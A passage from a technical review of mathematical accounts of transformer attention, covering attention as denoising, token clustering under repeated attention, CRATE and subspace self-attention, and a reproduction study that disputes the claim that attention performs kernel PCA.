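The second algorithm is the one that diffusion models approximate. A noisy image attends to a fixed set of clean training images xⱼ. If the remaining noise variance is σₗ² and the layer lowers it by δ, the update is

z ← (1 − γ) z + γ Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ, with γ = δ / (2σₗ²)

The kernel has bandwidth σₗ, which shrinks with every layer, whereas Smart and colleagues keep the bandwidth constant. The bandwidths differ because, with clean images, the kernel must be as wide as the remaining noise to reproduce the noisy density. Noisy tokens already contain that noise, so any extra width adds unwanted blur.

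Rosu and colleagues trained a six-layer model of this kind on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with noise about five times as large as the spread of the data. They measured its output on new images after each layer:

| Layer | Root-mean-square error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 347 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 198 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 100 |
| 4 | 10.05 | 44 |
| 5 | 10.12 | 22 |
| 6 | 10.15 | 20 |

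After the third layer, the outputs became much more realistic, as the falling FID shows, but they moved slightly further from the correct image. The model was turning each new image into a similar one from the training set. The algorithm treats the training set as a complete list of possible clean images. As the bandwidth narrows, the estimated density splits into a separate peak for each training image, and the reversed diffusion ends at one of the peaks. Ending there is correct if the input is a noisy training image but wrong if it is a noisy new image. The model produced training images even when it started from pure noise.

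Replacing the training images with a small number of learned vectors reduced this problem. With 400 such vectors per layer, the error was 7.23 and the FID 219, compared with 10.08 and 22 for the exact algorithm. The exact algorithm's squared error is therefore 1.94 times as large, close to the factor of two between returning one randomly chosen context vector and returning the posterior mean. This suggests that the learned vectors help mainly by making the model average instead of retrieve. The high FID fits this explanation, because averages of images look blurred. The learned vectors are model weights, like the patterns in the Hopfield module of the Energy Transformer, so the tokens in the prompt are no longer cleaning one another.

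The third algorithm removes noise at different rates in different directions, which scaled identity matrices cannot do. When Rosu and colleagues allowed diagonal matrices, the error with 400 learned vectors fell to 7.04. Each layer of one such model cleaned a roughly separate patch of the image.

The model also received clean images of the same class as the noisy one, in addition to the training set. On CIFAR-10, with noise ten times the spread of the data, the error was 134 without these images and 10.3 with two of them. Using 60 instead of two lowered the error only to 9.8. The error of 134 probably reflects failed training, since returning the average training image should do far better.

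### What happens when the layers keep going

A separate line of research concerns where tokens end up if attention continues indefinitely. It models them as particles that attract one another, with time in place of depth. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) started this work. According to the summary in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025), the 2023 paper proved that tokens gather around limiting objects that depend on their starting positions.

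Later papers keep the tokens on a sphere, as normalisation does. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) proves that, in a range of settings, all tokens converge to a single cluster, as in blurring mean shift. It notes that this result depends on specially chosen matrices and that convergence may take a very long time. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the tokens first stay near a configuration of several clusters for a period that grows exponentially with β.

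The clusters last so long because the softmax almost isolates them from each other. If two clusters lie at right angles on a sphere of radius 1, a token gives each member of the other cluster e^(−β) times the weight it gives a member of its own. For β = 10, that is about 0.005%. The clusters drift together extremely slowly at first, then faster as they approach and the weights between them grow. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes the resulting energy curve as a staircase, with long plateaus and a sudden jump whenever two clusters merge.

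Clusters also form under the causal mask that language models use. In a simulation in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024), 200 tokens gathered into seven clusters by time 150 and hardly moved between then and time 500. The paper argues that such temporary clusters matter more in practice than the final collapse, because a real network has a limited number of layers. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) likewise finds that, when the number of tokens is finite, states with many clusters, formed from tokens that start close together, are long-lived but not permanent.

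Whether clustering counts as denoising depends on the clean data. Tight clusters are the right result if the clean vectors are a few separate points, but if the clean vectors lie on a curve, clustering destroys the tokens' positions along it. A token in one of seven point-like clusters can carry at most 2.8 bits of information, whatever the dimension of its vector. Smart and colleagues connect the two lines of research by noting that some concentration of the tokens can help Stage 2, while running Stage 1 for too long ends in collapse and can make the estimates worse.

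The tokens don't always settle. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) describes how they can keep moving indefinitely when the matrices make them repel each other. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) finds lasting, complicated motion in simple models with constant matrices and tokens confined to ellipses. The ellipses are relevant to real models because RMSNorm's learned factors stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid.

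### How far these models are from real transformers

Smart and colleagues' algorithm has one head, uses the same scaled identity matrices in every layer, and has no MLPs, position encoding or normalisation. They chose its weights instead of training them, and say they haven't established that trained transformers work this way. Rosu and colleagues trained their models, but restricted the attention matrices to scaled identities or diagonal matrices. A language model, by contrast, has different matrices in each layer, and its heads have low-rank score matrices.

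The skip connections also differ, since a standard one doesn't shrink the old vector. The original token vector remains in the residual stream as one term of a growing sum. Stage 2 requires reading that vector separately, which a later head has no direct way to do.

The theory also assumes that all tokens are independent samples from one distribution with the same amount of noise. Words in a sentence depend on one another and play different roles, so differences between tokens may not be noise. With a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so no other token can help to clean it, and the second can use only one other token. The algorithm needs hundreds or thousands of tokens to estimate the clean distribution, and tokens near the start of a text never have that many.

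## Attention as projection onto learned subspaces

A model does not need many similar tokens in its context if its weights store the structure those tokens share. In this version of the claim, each attention head learns a subspace during training and strengthens the part of a token vector that lies in that subspace. The context is then needed only to identify which subspace a token belongs to, whereas the single-layer denoiser had to estimate the subspace itself from its context. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* builds a network on this idea, called CRATE, in which each layer approximates an optimization step. CRATE performs respectably, but the approximations reverse the intended effect of the attention step, and the network works best when its heads are not required to project.

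### Tokens near several subspaces

Suppose the tokens fall into H groups, each near its own p-dimensional subspace. A matrix Uₖ describes subspace k. Its p columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying a token by Uₖᵀ gives its p coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying by UₖUₖᵀ projects it onto the subspace. Wang and colleagues write a token from group k as

z = Uₖa + Σⱼ Uⱼeⱼ, where j runs over the other groups

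The entries of a have variance 1 and those of eⱼ have variance δ². The signal is the part of the token in its own subspace, and the noise is the part in the other groups' subspaces. The theory also assumes that all the subspaces are at right angles to each other. The noise therefore has no component in the token's own subspace, so projecting onto that subspace would recover the signal exactly.

Wang and colleagues base their model, which they call idealized, on studies which found that token vectors in trained language models are sums of a few features from a large collection. This evidence fits the model only loosely, because a vector that sums several features lies partly in several subspaces. For example, if a token's identity and the previous token's identity lay in different subspaces, one of them would be noise under the model, and perfect denoising would delete it.

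### Coding rate and sparse rate reduction

The derivation of CRATE needs a measure of how compactly a set of tokens is arranged. It uses the coding rate, which is roughly the number of bits per token needed to store the tokens with a total squared error of ε². If the tokens are Gaussian with mean zero and have variance vᵢ along their i-th main direction, the coding rate is

R(Z) = ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + d·vᵢ/ε²)

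Here Z is the matrix whose columns are the N tokens, and d is the number of entries in each token. The ratio d·vᵢ/ε² compares the variance in a direction with the squared error allowed there. If all the variance lies in one direction and the ratio there is 100, the coding rate is 3.3 bits. Splitting the same variance evenly between two directions raises it to 5.7 bits. A low coding rate therefore means the tokens vary along few directions or vary only a little.

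CRATE's objective, sparse rate reduction, combines two coding rates with a count of nonzero entries:

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ · (number of nonzero entries in Z)

The compression term Rᶜ(Z) = Σₖ R(UₖᵀZ) sums the coding rates of the tokens' coordinates in each subspace, with p in place of d. Maximizing the objective spreads the tokens out as a whole, makes them compact within each subspace, and sets many entries to zero. Each CRATE layer has an attention step, which should lower Rᶜ, and a sparsification step, which replaces the MLP and handles the other two terms. The sparsification step moves each token towards a code from which a learned dictionary can rebuild it, subtracts a small constant from every entry, and sets negative results to zero.

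The exact gradient of Rᶜ shows what the attention step ought to do. Within one subspace, let r = p·v/ε² be the variance ratio for some direction. A downhill step multiplies the tokens' coordinates along that direction by

1 − c/(1 + r)

where c depends on the step size. With c = 0.5, the tokens keep 99.5% of their size along a direction with r = 100, but only 55% along one with r = 0.1. Like blurring mean shift, the step keeps directions along which the tokens vary widely and shrinks the rest.

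A longer 2024 version of *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* proves that, when the noise is tiny and the network's dimensions resemble CRATE's, this exact step moves each token towards the nearest subspace. The dimensions matter because an image with 196 tokens and six 64-dimensional subspaces has about 33 tokens per subspace, so most directions in each subspace are nearly empty, and the step shrinks noise in those directions. If each group had thousands of tokens that filled its subspace evenly, every direction would have the same large r. The step would then shrink signal and noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio would not change.

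### From the gradient to an attention layer

The exact gradient requires inverting a large matrix for each subspace. CRATE's derivation avoids this with an approximation that amounts to replacing 1/(1 + r) with 1 − r. The multiplier becomes 1 − c + c·r, which is accurate only when r is well below 1. For r = 100 and c = 0.5, it is 50.5 instead of the exact 0.995. The approximation therefore fails for the directions that carry the signal, because r is large there.

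The approximate gradient contains the matrix ZᵀUₖUₖᵀZ, which lists the dot products between all pairs of tokens within subspace k. The derivation replaces it with its softmax, so that each token draws mainly on tokens from its own group. This also keeps the large directions from exploding, because the weights sum to one. The result is

new Z = (1 − c) Z + c′ Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ softmax(ZᵀUₖUₖᵀZ)

with c′ as another constant. The factor 1 − c is a skip connection that shrinks the old vector. The network as built leaves it out and uses a plain skip connection, so its attention step can only add.

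*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* also supports this layer with its denoising formula for a single token. When the noise is small, the posterior mean of a noisy token x is approximately

Σₖ wₖUₖUₖᵀx, with wₖ proportional to exp(‖Uₖᵀx‖²/2σ²)

This softmax is taken over subspaces. In the attention layer, each head has its own softmax over tokens, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs without weighting them against each other. This difference eliminates the denoising for a single token, though the paper treats it as minor. A softmax over one token always equals 1, so the sum is Σₖ UₖUₖᵀx, which equals x if the subspaces are orthogonal and together span the whole space.

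### Subspace self-attention

Wang and colleagues keep the attention step and drop the sparsification step. Their update, subspace self-attention with a skip connection, is

new Z = Z + η Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ φ(ZᵀUₖUₖᵀZ)

In a head's term, ZᵀUₖUₖᵀZ scores each pair of tokens by their dot product in subspace k. The function φ, normally the softmax, turns the scores into weights. The head uses these weights to average the tokens' coordinates in the subspace, UₖᵀZ. The leftmost Uₖ turns the averages back into full-size vectors, and η sets how much of them the layer adds.

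This is ordinary attention with a head's four matrices tied together. The query, key and value matrices are all Uₖᵀ, and the output matrix is Uₖ. The score matrix M and the value-output matrix OV therefore both equal the projection UₖUₖᵀ, so the head also meets the condition for following an energy. O'Desky's eigenvalue result rules out this form for ordinary trained heads, because the nonzero eigenvalues of a projection all equal 1.

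### The signal-to-noise theorem

Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every layer multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio of each group by the same factor, 1 + ητ. The ratio therefore grows exponentially with depth. They call this a linear rate, a term from optimization for a constant factor per step. With ητ = 0.5, twelve layers would raise the ratio about 130-fold.

The number τ comes from a change to the softmax. After computing the weights, φ replaces every weight above τ with τ and every other weight with zero. Since τ is greater than ½, at most one token can pass. What happens in head k depends on the token's group:

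- A token from group k has a dot product of about p with itself. Its dot products with other tokens are much smaller, at most a few times √(p log N). It therefore gives itself nearly all the weight, passes the threshold, and receives ητ times its own signal.
- A token from another group has only noise in this subspace. Some token from group k almost certainly matches that noise better than the token matches itself. No weight exceeds ½, so all of them become zero and the head adds nothing.

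The signal therefore grows relative to the noise without any noise being subtracted, and because the signal is larger, the same argument applies at the next layer. The thresholded softmax identifies which group a token belongs to, so it can choose between subspaces, which CRATE's plain sum of heads cannot do.

The trained networks use the ordinary softmax, so head k also adds a term to tokens from other groups. With many tokens, this term points along the token's own noise, because the tokens that best match that noise get the most weight. With 12 subspaces of 64 dimensions, δ = 0.2 and η = 1, a layer would double the signal and increase the noise by about 27%, so the signal-to-noise ratio would still improve by a factor of about 1.6, compared with the theorem's maximum of nearly 2.

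The proof's explicit constants are far from practical settings. Even with two groups, the proof requires about 180,000 tokens, subspaces of nearly 1,300 dimensions and a δ of at most 0.012, which means a signal-to-noise ratio above 80 before the first layer. Such constants are often much stricter than necessary, and Wang and colleagues report that simulations with δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.5 support the theorem. But they tested this only on synthetic tokens with known subspaces and didn't measure the signal-to-noise ratio in their trained networks.

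### Networks without feed-forward layers

Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of attention-only network, one with subspace self-attention and one with ordinary attention. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the subspace version classified 71.7% of images correctly, compared with 79.5% for CRATE, which also has sparsification steps. The ordinary version scored 69.5%, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer. The second pair had less training data, so its scores can't be meaningfully compared with those of the first.

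The attention-only networks were also smaller, with 22 million parameters to CRATE's 39 million in Wang and colleagues' table. However, the longer version of *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, the source of the 79.5% result, lists 22.8 million parameters for the same CRATE model when trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The extra 16 million may belong to the larger output layer needed for pretraining on about 21,000 classes. In that case, omitting the sparsification steps lowered accuracy by nearly 8 percentage points and reduced the model's size much less than the table suggests.

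For language, they trained on web text and compared the results with GPT-2's. The table gives the loss on Wikipedia text (lower is better) and the accuracy on two tests, predicting the last word of a passage and choosing a missing name from ten options.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Wikipedia loss | Last word | Missing name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace attention, base | 24 | 102M | 4.65 | 25% | 74% |
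| Subspace attention, medium | 36 | 182M | 4.22 | 29% | 77% |
| Ordinary attention, no MLPs | 24 | 122M | 4.19 | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-2, with MLPs | 12 | 124M | 4.13 | 40% | 84% |

Removing the MLPs from the model with ordinary attention raised perplexity by only about 6%. On newspaper text, the model without MLPs had a lower loss than GPT-2, 5.52 against 5.75. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the MLPs, because extra attention layers made up for them. Wang and colleagues describe the two models as identical apart from the MLPs, yet they list twice as many layers and wider token vectors for the attention-only model.

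The subspace form reduces performance much more. The base model's perplexity on Wikipedia text is about 1.7 times that of GPT-2. With 50% more parameters, the medium model nearly matches ordinary attention on this measure, but it is still much worse at predicting the last word of a passage. That word often appears earlier in the passage, so finding and copying it helps. This weakness resembles Candanedo's induction results, and a likely cause is that subspace attention makes the scores between tokens symmetric.

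In a third experiment, small models learned linear functions of 20 inputs from examples in the prompt. Some of the functions depended on only three of the inputs. Attention-only networks with 32 layers came close to the accuracy of a 16-layer transformer with MLPs. This task suits attention because its solution depends on dot products between examples.

Wang and colleagues' results don't support their broad conclusion that subspace denoising is the core mechanism behind transformers and that MLPs contribute only marginal gains. The image networks lost 3 to 8 percentage points, and the language model that came closest to GPT-2 used ordinary attention, whose heads don't have to project onto a subspace.

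### Whether the attention step compresses

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, tested the attention step on its own. They passed random Gaussian tokens through 12 attention layers with random subspaces, and computed the compression term Rᶜ before and after each layer using the same subspaces. The step should have lowered Rᶜ but raised it at every layer.

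Hu and colleagues trace this to the missing shrink factor. Without it, the approximate multiplier 1 − c + c·r becomes 1 + c·r, which enlarges every direction. Descending along the exact gradient did lower Rᶜ. Using the approximate gradient with both terms but without the softmax still raised it, as expected when r is large. They didn't test the derived step, which has both the softmax and the shrink factor.

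But a layer can raise the coding rate and still denoise. In the theorem of Wang and colleagues, each layer enlarges the signal without changing the noise, so Rᶜ rises while the signal-to-noise ratio improves. The coding rate depends on the overall size of the vectors, which normalisation later removes. Subtracting the attention output instead of adding it lowers Rᶜ, but under the theorem's assumptions it would worsen the ratio by shrinking the signal without changing the noise. Compression and denoising are therefore different goals for this layer, although the derivation of CRATE treats them as closely related.

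Accuracy follows neither goal consistently. Hu and colleagues trained several versions of a small CRATE network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes:

| Attention step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied output matrix, as derived | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| Same, but subtracted | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Output matrix transposed | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| Output matrix trained freely | 86.7% | 62.4% |

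The last row is the standard CRATE. Its developers replaced the tied output matrix with a free one because this made training much faster. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues also tried the identity as the output matrix, which gave 83.2%, and a random matrix that stayed fixed during training, which gave 80.7%. The worst of all six versions was the only one whose heads project tokens onto their own subspaces and add the result. It scored nearly 4 points below the version with a random output matrix, so the projection doesn't seem to be what makes CRATE work.

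The language models of Wang and colleagues probably had free output matrices too. Their parameter counts match two full-size matrices per attention layer, but fully tied subspace attention needs only one. If so, the results for "subspace attention" in the language table come from heads that read from a subspace but can write outside it.

### What trained CRATE layers do

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* reports that trained CRATE layers meet their design goals. On 1,000 ImageNet images, both the compression term and the share of nonzero entries fell from layer to layer in most cases, and trained networks did this much better than untrained ones. Hu and colleagues found that training made the full objective worse. They wrote it as a quantity to minimize,

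λ · (number of nonzero entries) + Rᶜ − R

At the start of training, this quantity fell across roughly the first nine of 12 layers and then rose. During training, it increased at almost every layer. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained network compresses too much and that training restores useful information.

Both findings may be true. The CRATE paper tracked two terms separately, whereas Hu and colleagues tracked a sum that also includes −R, the reward for spreading the tokens out. If training lowers Rᶜ but lowers R even more, compression improves and the sum gets worse. The studies also used different networks and images, with larger models on ImageNet in one and a small model on CIFAR in the other.

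Hu and colleagues' results could still conflict with the CRATE paper's on sparsity. They used λ = 0.1 and token vectors with 384 entries. If their images had 196 tokens, as in their random-token test, and half the entries were nonzero, the first term would be about 3,800. The two coding rates would be around a thousand each and would largely cancel, so the sum would depend mostly on the number of nonzero entries. Its rise during training would then be hard to reconcile with the falling share of nonzero entries in the CRATE paper. Separate values for the three terms would settle this, but Hu and colleagues report only the sum for their trained networks.

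Neither measurement shows that attention does the compressing. The CRATE paper measured Rᶜ after each attention step, but a sparsification step comes between attention steps. It sets entries to zero, which removes part of a vector and usually lowers the coding rate. Each layer also has its own learned subspaces, so the measure changes with depth. Hu and colleagues suspect that zeroing negative entries helps with compression. This would fit the measurements in Pythia and Qwen, where the MLP, not attention, lowered the effective rank.

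The objective may still be useful for predicting how well a network generalizes. Across 64 CRATE networks, those with lower values of the objective tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The rank correlation was 0.45 for the narrower networks and 0.41 for the wider ones, slightly better than for any other measure Hu and colleagues tried. Adding the objective to the training loss improved accuracy by between 0.03 and 1.1 percentage points. The weakest version gained the most, while the standard CRATE gained only about 0.1 points.

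### What a purpose-built network can show about standard attention

CRATE shows that a network with heavily restricted attention can learn to classify photographs well. With about 22 million parameters, the network reached 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 72.4% of a standard vision transformer of the same size. Enlarging it to 78 million parameters raised accuracy only to 71.3%, slightly below the 71.5% of a standard transformer with under 6 million.

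Good performance is weak evidence about mechanism, because trained layers may not do what they were designed to do. Removing the constraint on CRATE's output matrix, for example, improved its performance by 10 to 19 points, even though the change breaks the derivation of its attention step. The language models of Wang and colleagues also did better with ordinary attention. These results suggest that projection isn't what makes attention effective, because if it were, building it in should have reduced performance only slightly.

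The measures are also hard to apply to standard transformers. Hu and colleagues note that sparse rate reduction isn't properly defined when queries, keys and values have separate matrices. The signal-to-noise ratio has the same problem, because a standard head can use different subspaces to compute its scores, read its values and write its output. A direct test would be to look for groups of tokens near the subspace that a head writes to, then check whether the head's OV matrix acts on them like a projection.

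The tied language models of Xu and colleagues, which still let queries and keys differ, lost almost nothing in perplexity. Subspace attention, which also forces queries to equal keys, performed much worse in language models. This suggests that the loss comes from the symmetric score, which treats attention as a measure of similarity, rather than from tying what a head compares to what it passes on.

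## The claim that attention performs kernel principal component analysis

Subspace self-attention performs a projection because its designers tied its matrices together. Teo and Nguyen (2024) argue in *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis* that ordinary attention already performs one. In their account, the keys of each input determine the axes of the projection, and training makes the value vectors fit those axes. The algebra holds for value vectors of one particular form, but measurements on trained models have not found that form.

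### Principal component analysis and its kernel version

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. It subtracts the mean from the points and computes their covariance matrix C, the average of xxᵀ over the centered points x. The principal axes are the eigenvectors of C, the directions u that satisfy Cu = λu. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the points along u, and u·x is the coordinate of a point on that axis. Keeping only the k coordinates with the largest variances gives the closest approximation of the points by a flat k-dimensional subspace. If the signal varies along a few directions and the noise is small and equal in every direction, dropping the other coordinates removes most of the noise.

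PCA subtracts the mean first, so it does not treat what all points share as signal. The tokens (1, 0.4), (1, −0.4) and (1, 0) from the earlier example have the mean (1, 0), so their only principal axis lies along the second entry, which holds the deviations.

Kernel PCA extends the method to curved structure. For example, no straight direction separates two concentric rings of points around the origin, but if we replace each point (x₁, x₂) with the features (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²), one of the principal axes measures the squared distance from the origin and separates the rings. We don't need to compute the features, because the dot product of two feature vectors is (x·y)², a kernel. Every principal axis with nonzero variance is a weighted sum of the centred feature vectors of the data, and the weights form an eigenvector of the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of those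 vectors. This works even when the feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

### From kernel PCA to the attention formula

Teo and Nguyen treat the keys kⱼ as the data and the query q as a new point. They start from features ψ whose dot product is the attention kernel, ψ(x)·ψ(y) = exp(x·y/√d), and rescale them:

φ(x) = ψ(x) / g(x), with g(x) = Σⱼ exp(x·kⱼ/√d)

For a query, g is the denominator of the softmax. Let u = Σⱼ cⱼφ(kⱼ) be a principal axis of the keys. (The mean drops out of this sum because the cⱼ add up to zero on any axis along which the keys vary.) The query's coordinate on the axis is

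φ(q)·u = Σⱼ cⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / (g(q) g(kⱼ)) = Σⱼ aⱼ · cⱼ/g(kⱼ)

where aⱼ are the usual attention weights. This is an attention output with cⱼ/g(kⱼ) as the value of token j. With one axis for each entry of the value vector, the whole output is a list of the query's coordinates.

This algebra proves that, for any set of keys, there are values with which attention performs kernel PCA. A real head, however, computes its values as Vxⱼ, where V is a learned matrix. Teo and Nguyen hypothesize that training makes these learned values converge to cⱼ/g(kⱼ). They offer experiments in support and leave a proof to future work.

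An exact match can't hold for every input, because cⱼ and g(kⱼ) depend on all the keys. If the three example tokens serve as their own keys and the division by √d is left out, the first axis requires the values 0.76, −0.76 and 0. A head can produce these by multiplying each token's second entry by 1.9. If the third token changes to (1, 1), the required values become 0.07, −0.57 and 0.27, but a fixed matrix V still gives the first two tokens their old values because those tokens haven't changed. An approximate match is more plausible in deeper layers, where token vectors already contain information about one another.

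The original example also shows that kernel PCA would not clean tokens in the sense of keeping what they share. With the required values, the head outputs about 0.08, −0.08 and 0 for the three tokens. These outputs are a reduced version of the tokens' deviations, and they omit the shared first entry.

### The evidence for the hypothesis

Teo and Nguyen base their case on a small vision transformer, ViT-tiny, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They first measured a projection error. If the output h really lists coordinates on axes of length 1 at right angles to each other, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between φ(q) and its projection is

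‖φ(q)‖² − ‖h‖²

The average of this quantity fell during training, which they interpret as the model learning to perform PCA.

They then tested the values directly by calculating the coefficients cⱼ implied by the trained values, multiplying them by the Gram matrix, and dividing the result entry by entry by the original coefficients. If the coefficients form an eigenvector of the matrix, all these ratios are equal. The differences between the ratios were close to zero, while the reported eigenvalues averaged about 40 and reached 648.

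Teo and Nguyen's third argument comes from a modified layer, Scaled Attention, which subtracts a weighted average of all the values from each value. One version reached 73.02% accuracy, compared with 72.18% for ordinary attention. They see this as further evidence because the modification follows from their formula. But for values of the form cⱼ/g(kⱼ), the subtracted term is proportional to the sum of the cⱼ, which is zero, so heads that already performed kernel PCA would gain nothing from the subtraction. The versions they trained also replaced the exact term with learned ones, so the improvement may have little to do with PCA.

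### The reproduction

In *A Reproduction Study*, Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025) computed the matrix of values that kernel PCA requires and compared it with the learned one. They ran each of the 1,140 attention heads in ten pretrained vision transformers on 100 images. The two matrices did not agree entry by entry to within about 0.001 in any of the 114,000 comparisons.

A head that performed kernel PCA could still fail this test, because eigenvectors have no fixed sign and the head could list the axes in any order. Sarıtaş and Yıldız added more lenient measures. They compared the columns of the two matrices by cosine similarity, both in their given order and after finding the best pairing. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two matrices arrange the tokens and does not depend on the order or signs of the columns. For all these measures, 1 is a perfect match.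 They repeated the comparison on nine language models, all encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, with text from Wikipedia.

| Similarity | Ten vision models | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, given order | 0.09–0.15 | 0.14–0.40 |
| Cosine, best pairing | 0.29–0.32 | 0.21–0.57 |
| Linear CKA | 0.05–0.11 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Kernel CKA | 0.25–0.32 | 0.28–0.45 |

A cosine of 0.32 means a learned column shares about 10% of its squared length with its best match among the predicted columns. Sarıtaş and Yıldız give no baseline for unrelated matrices. For 64 random columns with 197 entries, the best pairing would have an average cosine of roughly 0.15, so the learned and predicted values may overlap slightly. This would not be surprising, since keys and values are linear transformations of the same tokens. The highest score, 0.57, comes from the small model MiniLM and corresponds to only about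 a third of the squared length.

### Why the original measurements looked favourable

A projection can't make a vector longer, so the squared length ‖h‖² of the output should never exceed the squared length ‖φ(q)‖² of the feature vector it supposedly projects. But in the two small vision transformers that Sarıtaş and Yıldız trained, ‖h‖² was about a thousand times ‖φ(q)‖². This alone doesn't rule out values that are correct up to a constant factor, which the head's output matrix could undo, but the similarity scores are also low, and they don't depend on length.

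The mismatch also explains the falling error. Sarıtaş and Yıldız measured the absolute difference between ‖φ(q)‖² and ‖h‖². Since ‖φ(q)‖² was only about 0.001, the difference was almost equal to ‖h‖² and fell mainly because the outputs shrank. Teo and Nguyen's own curve probably fell for another reason. Sarıtaş and Yıldız report that the plot showed the logarithm of the error without indicating it, and that the original code left out a scaling factor, which inflated ‖φ(q)‖² to around e³⁵ even after 300 passes through the data. At that size the outputs hardly affect the error, so the curve must have followed the lengths of the queries.

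The eigenvalues differ even more. Sarıtaş and Yıldız found averages between 0.00003 and 0.00007, about a million times smaller than the reported 40. A simple bound supports the smaller values. The sum g(kⱼ) includes the key's own term, exp(‖kⱼ‖²/√d), so no diagonal entry of the Gram matrix can exceed 1, and the eigenvalues can't add up to more than the number of tokens. With the usual 197 tokens per image, the 64 largest eigenvalues average at most about 3, and none can reach 648. The reported numbers must therefore come from a different matrix, perhaps one without the division by g.

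With such small eigenvalues, near-zero differences between the ratios mean very little. Sarıtaş and Yıldız showed this by adding random noise to the true eigenvectors. The differences grew from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁷, but both sets of differences looked like zero in a plot like the original.

The ratios are also unreliable because Teo and Nguyen's formula for getting the coefficients from the values inverts the matrix that subtracts the mean, which has no inverse. Rounding errors can make a computer return an inverse anyway, and using it may add the same huge number to every coefficient. The Gram matrix sends a constant vector to zero, so all the ratios would then be close to zero whatever the head had learned. The inversion isn't needed, because the coefficients of a true axis already add up to zero. One can set cⱼ = g(kⱼ)vⱼ and check whether the result is an eigenvector.

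### What the reproduction leaves open

Sarıtaş and Yıldız acknowledge that they compared lengths instead of computing the full projection error, because they couldn't tell which output entry should belong to which axis. They also acknowledge standardizing the keys to keep the eigenvalue calculation stable. This changed the largest eigenvalue by up to a factor of about five, which is negligible compared with the gap to the reported values. But it could also have changed the axes, and they don't give similarity scores with and without standardization.

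Their language models were all encoders. In a decoder, each token sees a different set of keys and would need different axes. The value vector of an early token would have to fit all of these axes at once, so the hypothesis seems even less likely for decoders.

A head's value vectors may still span the same space as the principal axes, which is a weaker hypothesis. If we mix the entries of the value vectors with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the output matrix, the model computes exactly the same function. The training task therefore can't favour the individual axes over mixtures of them, and at most could favour the space they span. The reproduction doesn't settle whether it does, because such mixing can change both the cosines and the CKA scores. A test would need a baseline, since two unrelated 64-dimensional spaces in 197 dimensions already overlap by about a third.

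Teo and Nguyen last revised their paper in October 2024, before the reproduction, and do not appear to have published a reply. Nguyen has since co-written a different account, *Revisiting Transformers with Insights from Image Filtering and Boosting* (Abdullaev, Tkachenko and Nguyen, 2025), which treats attention as an image filter. Its basic theorem uses the identity as the value matrix, so the values are the noisy patches instead of eigenvector entries.

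### The robust variant

PCA is sensitive to a few badly corrupted measurements, and Teo and Nguyen reasoned that attention must share this weakness. Their remedy, RPC-Attention, adapts an established method called principal component pursuit. It splits the key matrix K into a low-rank part L, which contains the regular structure, and a sparse part S, which contains a few possibly large errors. It does so by minimizing

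(sum of the singular values of L) + λ · (sum of the absolute entries of S), subject to L + S = K

The standard algorithm alternates between computing S and computing L. It computes S by shrinking every entry of the current remainder towards zero, so that only large entries remain nonzero. It computes L by shrinking the singular values of what is left. Teo and Nguyen replace this second step with softmax attention, on the grounds that attention outputs tend to have low rank. After a few rounds, L becomes the layer's output.

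They tested this mostly in models with symmetric attention, where queries equal keys. In a small vision transformer, six rounds in the first layer raised ImageNet accuracy from 70.4% to 71.5%. On images altered by a simple adversarial attack, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 27.2%. In a language model, perplexity fell from 36.4 to 35.3 on clean text and from 44.3 to 43.2 on text with words replaced by "AAA". The relative gain was slightly smaller on the corrupted text, so in language the method seems to improve performance generally rather than make the model especially robust.

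The robust method raised ordinary attention's accuracy on ImageNet only from 72.1% to 72.3%. Teo and Nguyen explain that the algorithm was designed for a single data matrix and doesn't extend easily to separate queries and keys. Even without the robust method, ordinary attention beat the best robust symmetric model of the same size.

None of these gains depends on the disputed hypothesis. The algorithm uses attention as a rough low-rank approximation and never checks whether the values contain eigenvectors. Repeating attention and removing large entries could help whether or not they do, and the baselines apply attention only once. Sarıtaş and Yıldız also accept that the method may work but reject the derivation.

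### Why every head can be written this way

The resemblance between attention and projection doesn't depend on training at all. For any values vⱼ, define a direction in the feature space by

w = Σⱼ g(kⱼ) vⱼ φ(kⱼ)

where vⱼ stands for one entry of each value vector. Then φ(q)·w = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, which is that entry of the head's output. Every head, including one with random weights, therefore computes the dot products of a query's feature vector with some set of directions. To be kernel PCA, these directions must also have length 1, lie at right angles to each other, and follow the directions in which the keys vary most. Only these conditions say anything about what a head has learned.

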